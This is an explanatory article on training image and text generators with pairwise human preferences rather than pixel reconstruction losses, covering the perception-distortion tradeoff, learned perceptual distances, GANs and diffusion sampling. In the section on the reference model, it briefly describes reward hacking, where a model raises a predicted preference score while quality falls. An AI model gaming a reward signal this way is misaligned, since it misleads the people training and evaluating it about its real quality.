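# Training generative models on pairwise human preferences instead of reconstruction losses, and where it fails

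## Training objectives and human judgments

A generative model produces new images, sound or text, usually from an input such as a written prompt or a degraded recording. Almost all current ones are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the task as matching distributions. Real photographs, recordings or sentences come from an unknown probability distribution, and training adjusts the parameters until the model's own distribution is close to it. New samples from the model then resemble the real examples.

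The training objective, or loss, is a formula that measures how far a model's output is from the target. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. Someone who enlarges an old family photograph wants a picture that looks right, but the usual formulas have no term for that. Developers choose a loss that a computer can evaluate millions of times and rely on it to track what users want, which it does only up to a point. One alternative is to show a person two outputs for the same input, ask which is better, and train on the answers.

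### One small photograph, many sharp originals

Super-resolution is the enlargement of a small, blurred photograph. Researchers usually make the training data by shrinking sharp photographs, so each small input has a known original, called the reference. Enlarging a picture fourfold in each direction turns every input pixel into sixteen, and the small picture does not contain the information to fill them in. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) point out in *PULSE* that the number of sharp images that shrink to the same small one grows exponentially with the enlargement factor. They also generated visibly different faces that all shrink to the same low-resolution picture, so nobody could tell which one was the source without the original.

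A reconstruction loss leaves all but one of these candidates out of account. It measures how far the output lies from the single reference on file, and the two common versions do so pixel by pixel. Write $x(p)$ for the value of the output at pixel $p$, $y(p)$ for the value of the reference there, and $N$ for the number of pixels:

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\lvert x(p)-y(p)\rvert \qquad\qquad L_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\bigl(x(p)-y(p)\bigr)^2$$

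L1 averages the absolute differences and L2 the squared ones, so a few large errors weigh much more in L2. In a ten-pixel image, an output that misses every pixel by 1 and an output that misses only one pixel, by 10, both have an L1 loss of 1, but their L2 losses are 1 and 10. He and Cheng (2022), in *Revisiting L1 Loss in Super-Resolution*, object that L1 training fits the given image and does not account for the many other valid outputs for the same input. The objection also applies to L2.

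L2 was the default loss for a long time. Zhao, Gallo and colleagues (2015), in *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks*, found it in virtually all neural networks for image processing. They attributed this to its convenient mathematics and to the lack of any other loss for the job in Caffe, a popular software package at the time. They also noted that L2 correlates poorly with how people perceive image quality.

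In *PieAPP* (2018), Prashnani, Cai and colleagues showed people two distorted versions of a photograph beside the original and asked which was closer to it. 88% chose version B. Version A was closer by mean absolute error, which is L1 (8.8 against 16.7), and by root-mean-square error, the square root of L2 (15.5 against 28.9). It was also closer by eleven other measures, some of them modelled on human vision. The researchers chose this example to make their point, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. But people were judging similarity to the original, which these formulas are meant to measure, and not beauty.

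Competition results show a related split. NTIRE, a yearly group of image-restoration contests, ranks fourfold enlargements separately by PSNR, a logarithmic rescaling of L2 where higher is better, and by a perceptual score meant to reward visual realism. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 teams. One came 25th on PSNR and second on the perceptual score, and another came last on PSNR and fifth on the perceptual score, but one team won both rankings. The perceptual score only approximates perceptual quality, which means how natural outputs look regardless of their similarity to a particular reference. It adds up six automatic metrics, two of which (LPIPS and DISTS) compare the output with the original, and uses no human judges. The two rankings are therefore evidence that automatic metrics conflict with each other, but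 only indirect evidence that they conflict with human judgments.

### Diffusion models and language models

A diffusion model, the kind behind many current image generators, learns to remove noise. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a clean image, in amounts ranging from a trace to almost pure noise, and gives the network the noisy image and the noise level. The network predicts the noise as $\hat\epsilon$, and the loss is the squared error $\lVert\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\rVert^2$, which is again an L2 loss but applied to noise instead of a finished picture. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, typically over about a thousand steps in the original recipe. The overall layout settles before the fine detail. For enlargement, the network also receives the small photograph at each step. Lai and colleagues show that, apart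 from the weight given to each noise level, minimising this error raises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the training images.

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, summed over the text. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.2, the loss at that point is 1.61. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these next-token probabilities, so a lower loss means that the model gives the passage a higher probability.

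This is the counterpart, for text, of reconstructing a photograph, and the likeness is exact enough to write down. Treat the output $x$ of an enlargement network as the centre of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) of fixed width $\sigma$ at each pixel. The negative log-probability of the reference $y$ is then

$$-\log p(y) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_p \bigl(y(p)-x(p)\bigr)^2 + \text{constant},$$

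which is L2 up to a scale factor. *Super-Resolution with Deep Convolutional Sufficient Statistics* (2015) relies on this reading of the squared loss. Minimising L2 and raising next-token probability thus both make one recorded example more probable, whether or not a viewer or reader would have liked a different one just as well. They differ in what comes out. A language model spreads its probability over many continuations and then draws one, whereas a network trained on L2 has to settle on a single picture, and the picture with the lowest expected loss is a blurred average of the candidates.

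The mismatch also occurs in text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, observe that likelihood training makes no distinction between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and that it pushes a model to imitate poor human writing along with good. They trained models to summarise posts from the forum Reddit, some by likelihood alone and some on human comparisons as well. People preferred a comparison-trained model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to reproduce the references. Part of the advantage came from the comparison-trained models' longer summaries, but controlling for length lowered the preference by about 5%, which leaves most of the difference.

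### Fine-tuning and the reference model

Comparisons take people a lot of work to produce, and the roughly 65,000 that Stiennon and colleagues collected would be very little data for a network to learn English from. Developers therefore start with pretraining, a long training run on a very large set of ordinary examples using one of the losses above. They then fine-tune the network, adjusting the same parameters for a narrower task in a shorter run.

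Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a pretrained model's output with a fine-tuned model's. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Fine-tuning can use the same next-token loss as pretraining on better examples, but it then still trains the model to imitate specific texts token by token. Training on preferences works on the response as a whole and also gives the model a worse output to move away from, which imitation lacks.

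Before preference training starts, developers set aside a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. (It is unrelated to the reference image, which is a training example.) Training then penalizes the model for departing from this copy. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those used to train the reward model, the network that predicts human choices. Far from those outputs, the predicted score can rise while quality falls, which is called reward hacking.

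The usual basis for the price is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

Suppose that a model can turn a certain small photograph into only two pictures, a sharp one and a smooth one. The reference model produces each with probability 0.5, and after preference training the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the trained model from the reference model is

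$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.529-0.161=0.368.$$

The penalty would be zero with no change and only 0.020 with a shift to 0.6 and 0.4. It stays small for small departures, then rises steeply as they grow.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them in the example gives 0.511 instead of 0.368. If the trained model stopped producing the smooth picture, the original divergence would rise only to 0.693, while the swapped version would be infinite. Lai and colleagues show that pretraining by likelihood amounts to minimising the divergence with the data distribution first. This forces a model to keep some probability on everything that occurs in the data. The penalty that Stiennon and colleagues use puts the trained model first. The model can therefore stop producing some kinds of output and incur only a limited penalty, but the penalty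 becomes infinite if it produces any output to which the reference model assigns zero probability.

### Ratings and choices

Researchers could also ask people to score each output separately, commonly on a five-point scale of Bad, Poor, Fair, Good and Excellent. *Subjective Annotation for a Frame Interpolation Benchmark using Artefact Amplification* (2020) lists several problems with this method. People interpret the labels differently, especially in online crowds with mixed backgrounds, and the step from Bad to Poor need not equal the step from Good to Excellent. Participants who answer carelessly are also hard to detect.

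Suppose Anna rates two enlarged images 5 and 4, and Ben rates the same two 3 and 2. They agree that the first is better. But if Anna had rated only the second and Ben only the first, the second would have scored higher, 4 to 3. Asking each of them to choose between the two images removes this problem, because their choices don't depend on how each of them uses the rating scale.

Rating scales can vary substantially even after participants are carefully trained, according to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017). The guide describes pairwise comparisons as simpler for non-experts, more sensitive and less prone to measurement error. Webb and Picinali (2025) make much the same case for listening tests in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* and add that comparisons tire participants less.

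Comparisons are also attractive for training because a person can see which of two enlarged faces has a convincing eyelash without being able to draw one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour even if they cannot demonstrate it. Their judges compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, taking three to five seconds on average to answer. Judges could also mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare. The researchers claimed only that comparisons were easier for people than numerical scores "in some domains", and were equally useful for learning what people prefer.

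Ratings do not always do worse than pairwise comparisons. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) compares the two methods on computer-generated gestures. Their rankings had a moderate positive correlation, and the study concluded that both methods can give similar results. A comparison took 25 seconds on average and a rating took 31, a difference that matters little unless each participant makes a hundred or more judgments. The case for comparisons therefore rests more on consistency than on speed. It is strongest when the items are close in quality, as two outputs from the same model often are.

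Comparing every pair among $n$ outputs requires $n(n-1)/2$ judgments, which is 45 for ten outputs and 4,950 for a hundred. Webb and Picinali study how to manage with far fewer. A choice between two outputs also doesn't record how much better the winner was, or whether both were bad.

Training on pairwise human preferences may bring a generative model closer to its purpose than a reconstruction loss does. Whether it does depends first on why L1 and L2 losses differ from human judgment, and on how far other losses can correct this without asking people. Preferences become a training signal either through a reward model or through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without one. Another question is how much this has improved generated images and speech. The approach can fail because of the pairwise objective itself, because a predicted score rises without the quality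 improving, or because judges make mistakes or really disagree. Human approval can also be the wrong target, even with careful judges and a sound method. For example, people who compare two enlargements of a blurred face may choose the sharper, more lifelike one even if it shows a different person.

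## What L1 and L2 losses reward

L2 loss favours the mean of the possible outputs, which is blurred. L1 loss favours the median instead, which avoids some of the blur but distorts the picture in another way.

### The mean and the median

Fix one degraded input and look at a single pixel of the output. The input doesn't settle what the original value $Y$ of that pixel was, so treat $Y$ as random and write $m$ for its mean. For any output value $x$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

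$$E\bigl[(x-Y)^2\bigr] = (x-m)^2 + E\bigl[(Y-m)^2\bigr].$$

The cross term drops out because $Y-m$ averages to zero. The last term is the variance of $Y$, which does not depend on the output. The other term is zero only at $x=m$, so the mean minimises the expected L2 loss. This mean is called the conditional mean because it averages only over the originals that could have produced this input.

For L1, consider what happens when $x$ rises slightly. The output moves away from every possible value below it and towards every possible value above it, so the expected absolute error changes at the rate

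$$\frac{d}{dx}E\lvert x-Y\rvert = \Pr(Y<x)-\Pr(Y>x).$$

As the prediction $x$ increases, the expected L1 error falls while more of the probability lies above $x$ than below it, and rises once more lies below. The conditional median therefore minimizes the expected error.

Training pushes a network towards these values because the training data contains many similar inputs with different references. The input does not determine which reference it is paired with, so minimizing the average loss leads the network to output a compromise between them.

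Suppose a pixel is black (0) with probability 0.6 and white (255) with probability 0.4. The mean is $0.4\times255=102$, a dark grey, and the median is 0. A third option is to draw 0 or 255 at random with the same probabilities.

| Output | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 102 (the mean) | 15,606 | 122.4 |
| Always 0 (the median) | 26,010 | 102 |
| 0 or 255, drawn at random | 31,212 | 122.4 |

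Grey has the lowest squared error, even though it never occurs among the originals. Black has the lowest absolute error and does occur among them, but a network that always outputs black never produces the white that belongs there 40% of the time. The random draw always gives a value that occurs among the originals, and it gives white 40% of the time. Its squared error is exactly twice that of grey, and its absolute error is the same as grey's.

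Across a whole picture, these pixel-by-pixel choices produce recognisable faults. For example, a white line one pixel wide on a black background, such as a pale hair, might be equally likely to fall in any of five neighbouring columns, given the input. Each column is then white with probability 0.2. The L2 optimum is a faint band with the value 51 in all five columns. The L1 optimum is black everywhere, so the hair disappears. A sharp line in a randomly chosen column would look right to almost anyone, but on average it has twice the squared error of the faint band and 1.6 times the absolute error of the empty background.

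This also explains why L2 does not blur everything. When the input clearly shows where an edge runs, the possible originals all have it in the same place, so their average is sharp. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to remove noise and fill in missing colour values in photographs, and found that L2 preserved sharp edges well, since blurring them would have caused large errors. But L2 left visible splotches across flat areas such as sky, because it penalises small errors only lightly wherever they fall, while human eyes are more sensitive to slight variations in areas without texture. Training the same network on L1 removed the splotches from the sky in their example, although some artefacts remained in other images.

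### Accuracy against realism

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that no choice of formula, even one closer to human vision, removes the problem in general. They separate two properties of a restoration method. Distortion is the average dissimilarity $E[\Delta(Y,X)]$ between originals $Y$ and outputs $X$, where $\Delta$ can be any measure that is zero for identical images and never negative, including L1 and L2. Perceptual quality depends only on the gap $d(p_Y,p_X)$ between the distribution of natural images and the distribution of the method's outputs, and a gap of zero is perfect.

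The gap has a concrete meaning in experiments that ask people whether an image is real. Suppose that an observer sees a real image or an output with equal chance and knows both distributions. The best achievable rate of correct answers is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_Y,p_X),$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In a world where every input was like the uncertain pixel above, this observer would identify the grey outputs every time. Against a method that always outputs black, the observer would be right 70% of the time, and against random draws only 50%, which is guessing. Real viewers don't know the distributions and would do worse.

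The argument requires that the degradation lose information, so that at least some inputs could have come from several originals. If each input determined its original, a method could recover it exactly, with no distortion and perfect perceptual quality. Enlargement, denoising and deblurring normally meet this condition.

Blau and Michaeli illustrate the conflict with an original that can only be −1, 0 or 1. The method's input is this number plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. If the three values have probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the noisy input is 0.5, the conditional mean is about 0.34, which is not a possible original. Across all inputs, this mean, which is the L2-optimal output, can take any value between −1 and 1.

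The 0–1 loss forbids averaging. It is 1 for any output that differs from the original and 0 for an exact match, so the best output is always the single most probable original. With these probabilities, that output is 1 for every positive reading and −1 for every negative one, so 0 never appears even though it makes up a fifth of the originals. The researchers found the same effect in images of handwritten digits. They mixed in blank images so that one picture in eleven was blank, while each particular digit image had a probability of only 1 in 59,400. As they added noise, the blank image was more and more often the most probable original, and the 0–1 method erased digits, while the L2 method blurred them.

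The general proof covers every distortion measure. The output with the lowest expected distortion for a given input depends only on how plausible each original is for that input, not on how often the input occurs. If the frequencies of the inputs change, the distributions of originals and outputs both shift, and they stay equal under every such change only if the method draws each output at random in proportion to its plausibility. Random drawing can't be the only optimum, because if it minimises the expected distortion, all the outputs it draws for an input must tie, and a method that always used one of them would do just as well. So a measure with a unique best method cannot guarantee realistic outputs across even slightly different conditions. If several methods tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them produces outputs with the wrong distribution.

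A measure may still work in a particular setting. If the value 0 never occurred in the example, the 0–1 loss would reproduce the distribution of −1 and 1 exactly. But developers usually want one loss for many noise levels and kinds of image, so they cannot rely on such a coincidence.

Blau and Michaeli then ask how realistic outputs can be at a given level of accuracy:

$$P(D)=\min\; d(p_Y,p_X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[\Delta(Y,X)]\le D.$$

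The minimum is over all methods that see only the degraded input. Raising the limit $D$ admits more methods, so the smallest achievable gap cannot grow. This alone would allow a flat curve, with no conflict between distortion and realism, but the results on optimal methods show why one can't rely on that. For most common choices of $d$, including total variation and the KL divergence, the curve is also convex, so a method that already has very low distortion can reduce it a little further only by giving up a lot of realism. The severity of the conflict depends on the distortion measure. In the experiments, it tended to be milder for measures that respond to the content of an image than for pixel errors.

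Perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, a loss of at most about 3 dB in PSNR. A model can achieve this quality by sampling from the distribution of possible originals given the input. Given that input, the sample and the true original are independent and have the same distribution, so the expected squared difference between them is twice the variance. The variance is the minimum squared error.

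The added error can be much smaller. For example, if an original value comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is independent with the same variance, the L2-optimal method halves the noisy reading. Its error is 0.5, but its outputs have a variance of only 0.5 and cluster too closely around zero. Multiplying the reading by 0.707 instead restores the variance to 1 and raises the error to 0.586, which is 17% above the minimum. This method needs no random draw because the noisy readings already vary enough.

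For squared error and one particular gap, the whole curve has a simple formula. The gap is the Wasserstein-2 distance: pair up outputs and originals so that the average squared difference is as small as possible, then take the square root. Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026), in *Flow Map Denoisers*, state the formula and credit it to Freirich and colleagues (2021):

$$D(P)=D^*+\bigl(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\bigr)^2.$$

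$D^*$ is the squared error of the conditional mean, $P^*$ is the gap between its outputs and natural images, and $P$ is the largest gap allowed. For each $P$, the best method is a weighted average of the conditional mean and a suitable method with perfect perceptual quality.

In the pixel example, $D^*$ is 15,606 and $P^*$ is its square root, about 125. Closing the gap completely raises the squared error to $15{,}606+15{,}606=31{,}212$, the same as for the random draw. Closing half of it raises the error to about 19,508, so the first half of the improvement adds 25% of $D^*$ and the second half adds 75%. The halfway method outputs 51 and 178.5, two greys that never occur. They are closer to real values than 102 is, which reduces the Wasserstein distance, but the ideal observer would still recognize every one of them as fake. The gain in realism for a given loss of accuracy therefore depends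 on how one measures realism, and Blau and Michaeli leave open which measure best fits human perception.

They also compared 16 enlargement methods on 100 test photographs. They measured realism with NIQE, an automatic score that needs no original, and distortion with six measures, including several that people regard as closer to human vision than squared error. On all six distortion measures, no method combined the lowest distortion with the best realism. Among the methods closest to that combination, the more accurate ones scored worse for realism. Among methods further from it, one could be better than another in both respects. This is consistent with the 2026 NTIRE enlargement contest, where one team won both rankings, because competing methods need not be at the theoretical limit.

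Perceptual quality in this sense is a poor goal on its own, because a program that ignored its input and returned a random photograph from a library would score perfectly. Someone comparing two enlargements of the same picture usually cares about both realism and faithfulness, and the theory doesn't cover how they weigh the two.

### What viewers preferred

Experiments with people had suggested the same result before the proof. *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (Ledig, Theis and colleagues, 2016) compares two image-enlargement networks that have the same architecture but different losses. SRResNet was trained on L2. SRGAN was trained on a loss that compares the internal features an image-recognition network computes for the output and the original, and adds a penalty when another network can tell the output from a real photograph. In the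 main test, 26 people rated enlargements of 100 photographs from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

| Method | PSNR (dB) | Mean opinion score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (repeats pixels) | 25.02 | 1.11 |
| Bicubic interpolation (smooths between pixels) | 25.94 | 1.47 |
| SRResNet, trained on L2 | 27.58 | 2.29 |
| SRGAN | 25.16 | 3.56 |
| Original photograph | – | 4.46 |

SRGAN has a lower PSNR than bicubic interpolation and barely a higher one than repeating pixels, but its opinion score is more than twice that of either. Its PSNR is 2.42 dB below SRResNet's, which corresponds to roughly 75% more squared error. That is less than the doubling that perfect realism can require.

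The raters' preference for SRGAN over SRResNet varied in size. SRGAN scored 3.72 and SRResNet 2.98 on a set of 14 images, but on a set of only five they scored 3.58 and 3.37, and the researchers could not establish that any loss was significantly best. The rating procedure may also have favoured realism. Raters practised on examples in which nearest-neighbour images represented a score of 1 and originals a score of 5, and they scored quality, so they had no obvious reason to mark down an output with convincing but wrong detail.

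SRGAN made two changes, and each one raised the opinion score and lowered PSNR when tested separately on the 14 images. When the penalty from the second network was added and L2 was kept, the score rose from 2.98 to 3.43 and PSNR fell from 28.49 to 26.92 dB. When L2 was replaced with a comparison of features, without that penalty, the score rose to 3.15 and PSNR fell to 27.19 dB.

Mustafa, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2021), in *Training a Task-Specific Image Reconstruction Loss*, asked people about faithfulness instead. They trained an image enlargement network called EDSR separately with each of eight losses, including L1, L2 and one of their own. To build their own loss, they trained eight small networks, each at a different image scale, to tell a single photograph from flawed reconstructions of it. They then froze these networks and used the squared difference between their internal responses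 to an output and to its reference as the loss. Participants recruited online saw the reference beside two outputs and chose the one that looked closer to it. Comparing every pair of losses on 50 photographs took 1,400 comparisons, and the researchers discarded 4.2% of them because participants had failed obvious test questions.

The new loss came first and L2 last. The researchers report a difference of only 0.09 dB in PSNR between them, but estimate that 94.7% of people would prefer the output from the new loss. They calculated that percentage from a scale fitted to all the comparisons. One unit on the scale means that 75% of people choose the better option, and the two losses were 2.4 units apart. The judges compared the two directly at most 50 times, so the exact percentage is less certain than the order. The PSNR difference is also uncertain. The paper's appendix lists 25.70 dB for the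 new loss and 25.28 dB for L2, a gap of 0.42 dB, on the collection from which the photographs came. The judges saw only a sample of that collection, which may explain the discrepancy.

The loss that people preferred also had the higher PSNR on either figure, so this isn't an example of the perception–distortion tradeoff. A small difference in PSNR can accompany a large visible one, and the researchers note that the differences between losses were mostly in smooth areas, which occupy a small share of the pixels. The result also shows that the L2-trained network had not reached the lowest possible squared error, even though it was trained to minimise it. Even plain L1 training gave EDSR a higher PSNR than L2 on all three test collections, although L2 was ahead of L1 in denoising. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found that switching to L1 during training can lead to a lower L2 error. The conditional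 mean minimises the expected L2 loss, but a network trained on that loss may end up some way from it.

Mustafa and colleagues also tested whether the losses that best predict human judgments of image quality are the best for training. They found little correlation across the eight losses. A formula fitted to human ratings can rank a fixed set of flawed images well and still guide training poorly, because the network produces new flaws as it trains.

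Far more comparisons are available for L2 as a measure of image similarity than as a training loss. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced BAPPS, a dataset of 64×64-pixel image patches. People saw a patch and two altered versions and chose the version closer to the original. The alterations included blur, noise, shifts and the outputs of real restoration programs. Each test example had five judgments, and a formula's score was the share of people it agreed with. If four of the five chose version A, a formula that rated A closer scored 80%.

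L2 scored 63.2% overall, where a coin toss would score 50%. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, though a formula could score higher than a typical individual by always matching the majority choice. On outputs from real restoration programs, L2 scored 60.3% and people scored 69.5%. L2 fell furthest behind people on conventional alterations such as blur and shifts, where it scored 59.9% and they scored 80.8%. Blurring changes pixel values relatively little but greatly changes how an image looks. SSIM, a popular formula that compares local structure, did no better overall than L2, at 63.1%. Distances that use the features of trained networks did better than both.

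*Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions* (Hepburn, Santos-Rodriguez and Portilla, 2024) reproduced the BAPPS result for Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, at 63.4%. On data from an image compression contest, the same distance scored only 53%, while learned distances scored around 73%. The researchers attribute part of the low score to how their fitting method handled unevenly spread data, so the 53% may understate how well pixel distances can perform.

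People in these comparisons judged similarity to an original they could see, so a better distance can reduce the fault that the comparisons reveal in L2. The perception–distortion tradeoff is a separate problem. It applies whenever the input is consistent with several originals, even if the distance perfectly matches human judgments of similarity.

### When the average is the right answer

When the aim is numerical accuracy and the penalty for an error grows with its square, no output does better on average than the conditional mean. Suppose brightness in a scan represents the amount of some substance, and someone wants the total over 1,000 pixels, each independently 0 or 255 with the probabilities used earlier. The conditional means add up to 102,000, with a typical error of about 3,950. Random draws also give 102,000 on average, but their typical error is about 5,590. The medians add up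 to zero. The L2 output would look like a featureless grey patch, but it would give the most accurate total of the three.

Blau and Michaeli say accuracy may matter more than appearance in fields such as medical imaging, and Ledig and colleagues warn that methods that invent fine detail may be less suitable for medical or surveillance work. The mean also has limits in medical imaging. A doctor who needs to know whether a small bright spot is present learns little from a faint grey one, which could mean either that a weak spot is certainly there or that a strong one may be. The probability of each possible original would help the doctor more than any single image.

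An L2 loss also trains a diffusion model to predict an average, both of the noise and of the clean image, but the model can still produce sharp images. Zilberstein and colleagues describe the same relation for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns an average direction of movement from noise towards data. If the model jumped straight to the predicted clean image, the result would be a blurred mean. Working in small steps avoids this because each step rules out some candidates. At the start almost every image is still possible and the average is vague, but by the last steps the remaining candidates are so alike that their average is sharp.

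## Realistic outputs without preference data

A diffusion model trained with an L2 loss can produce sharp images, so blur alone is a weak reason to collect pairwise preferences. Developers can also replace L1 and L2 with a distance that better matches human vision, or add a loss that penalises outputs for looking artificial. Preference training has the most to add when the goal is outputs that people like better than the training examples, which none of these methods is designed to produce.

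### Distances fitted to human choices

Zhang and colleagues used their patch comparisons to build a distance called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It compares how an image-classification network responds to two images. The network processes an image in layers, and at each position in a layer it computes a list of numbers, called features, that depend on patterns such as edges and textures. LPIPS scales every list to length one, takes weighted squared differences between the output $x$ and the reference $y$, averages them over positions and adds up the layers:

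$$d(x,y)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\bigl\lVert w_l\odot\bigl(f^{\,l}_{hw}(x)-f^{\,l}_{hw}(y)\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2.$$

Here $f^{\,l}_{hw}$ is the scaled list at position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, which has $H_l\times W_l$ positions, and $w_l$ holds one weight per feature. Blurring a patch of grass removes texture that many features depend on, so it raises LPIPS much more than L2.

The weights are fit to human choices. A small extra network takes the distance of each of two altered patches from the original and predicts the probability that people will pick the first. Training adjusts the weights to make the choices people made more probable. With the classification network AlexNet, there are only 1,152 weights to fit, and about half end up at zero.

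The human choices add little. L2 matched people's choices 63.2% of the time, AlexNet's features with equal weights 68.9%, and the same features with weights fitted to those choices 69.8%. Most of the improvement over L2 came from what the network had learned by classifying photographs. When Zhang and colleagues retrained all of AlexNet on the judgments, agreement rose from 76.8% to 80.6% on the kinds of artificial alteration used in training, but fell from 65.0% to 64.3% on the outputs of real restoration programs. Researchers still use these judgments to study which features work best. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on different mixtures of classifying images and modelling their distribution. Networks trained on the mixtures matched human similarity judgments better than those trained on either objective alone.

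Prashnani and colleagues' PieAPP measure relies more heavily on human choices. Its network computes an image's error score against a reference, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two images' scores into the share of people expected to choose each one. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares, which is an L2 loss on votes instead of pixels. In the example where 88% of people chose version B, PieAPP gives A an error of 2.541 and B an error of 0.520, so the predicted share for B is 88.3%.

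In a test on 40 photographs and 31 kinds of distortion that were absent from its training data, PieAPP picked the wrong image in 9.25% of the pairs on which more than 65% of people agreed. The next best measure was wrong on 24.85% of those pairs, and L1 and L2 were wrong on about 36% and 33%.

Both distances still need a reference, and many tasks have no single right one. For the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk", the training photograph with that caption is only one of many good answers, and a fine picture of another lighthouse would be far from it by almost any distance. Enlargement does have a suitable reference, but the perception–distortion tradeoff applies to every distance, including learned ones. LPIPS and PieAPP also assign the reference a distance of zero, so no output can score better than the original, even if the original is dull or badly lit.

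### Adversarial losses

An adversarial loss can work without measuring an output's distance from a particular reference. Developers alternately train two networks, a generator and a discriminator, which together form a generative adversarial network (GAN). They train the discriminator to estimate the probability that an image is a real photograph and not the generator's output, and they train the generator to raise that probability for its own images. The penalty in SRGAN, the enlargement network that Ledig and colleagues tested, works this way.

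If an image has probability $p$ among real photographs and $q$ among outputs, and the discriminator receives both kinds equally often, its best estimate of the probability that the image is real is $p/(p+q)$. In the earlier example, a pixel is black with probability 0.6 and white with probability 0.4. The grey that minimises L2 never occurs among the originals, so the best estimate for it is zero, and training pushes the generator away from it. If the generator always produces black, the estimates are $0.6/1.6=0.375$ for black and 1 for white, so producing some white raises its score. Once it produces white 40% of the time, both estimates are 0.5 and no further change raises the score. To vary its output for the same input in this way, the generator also needs random numbers as input.

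In practice, the two networks can oscillate instead of settling, and the generator may produce only a few convincing kinds of image. A discriminator that receives only the output also can't penalise a realistic picture of the wrong face, so SRGAN's loss still includes a comparison with the original.

### Sharp samples from averaged guesses

Diffusion models are trained to sample from the same distribution without a second network, and *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) reports that they produce high-quality samples with enough steps. At any step, subtracting the predicted noise from the noisy image gives a one-step guess at the clean one. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* that the guess with the lowest squared error is an average of all the training images, weighted toward those closer to the noisy input. *Distributional Shrinkage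 I* (2025) finds that, in two-dimensional test data, such guesses crowd together inside the region the real data occupy.

Data that equal −1 or +1 with equal chance are enough to show how a model can get from these averages to realistic samples. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and call the noisy value $x$. The weights of the two candidates are proportional to $e^{-(x-1)^2/2\sigma^2}$ and $e^{-(x+1)^2/2\sigma^2}$. After common factors cancel, the weighted average is

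$$m_\sigma(x)=\frac{e^{x/\sigma^2}-e^{-x/\sigma^2}}{e^{x/\sigma^2}+e^{-x/\sigma^2}}=\tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is 0 at 0. At high noise, $x/\sigma^2$ is usually small, so the guess is near 0, a value that never occurs in the data. At low noise, the guess is almost always close to −1 or 1.

To generate a value, the model starts from strong noise and lowers $\sigma$ gradually. Dodson and colleagues use the equation

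$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma}=\frac{x-m_\sigma(x)}{\sigma}.$$

In a step-by-step approximation, halving $\sigma$ moves $x$ halfway towards the current guess. Starting from $x=4$ at $\sigma=8$ gives the following path:

| Noise level σ | Current value x | One-step guess tanh(x/σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

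The last step goes all the way to the guess, so the result is 1. A jump straight from $\sigma=8$ would have returned 0.06, which corresponds to a blurred picture. Starting from −4 mirrors this path and ends at −1. Half of all starting values are positive, so half the samples come out as 1 and half as −1, as in the data, even though every guess along the way was an average.

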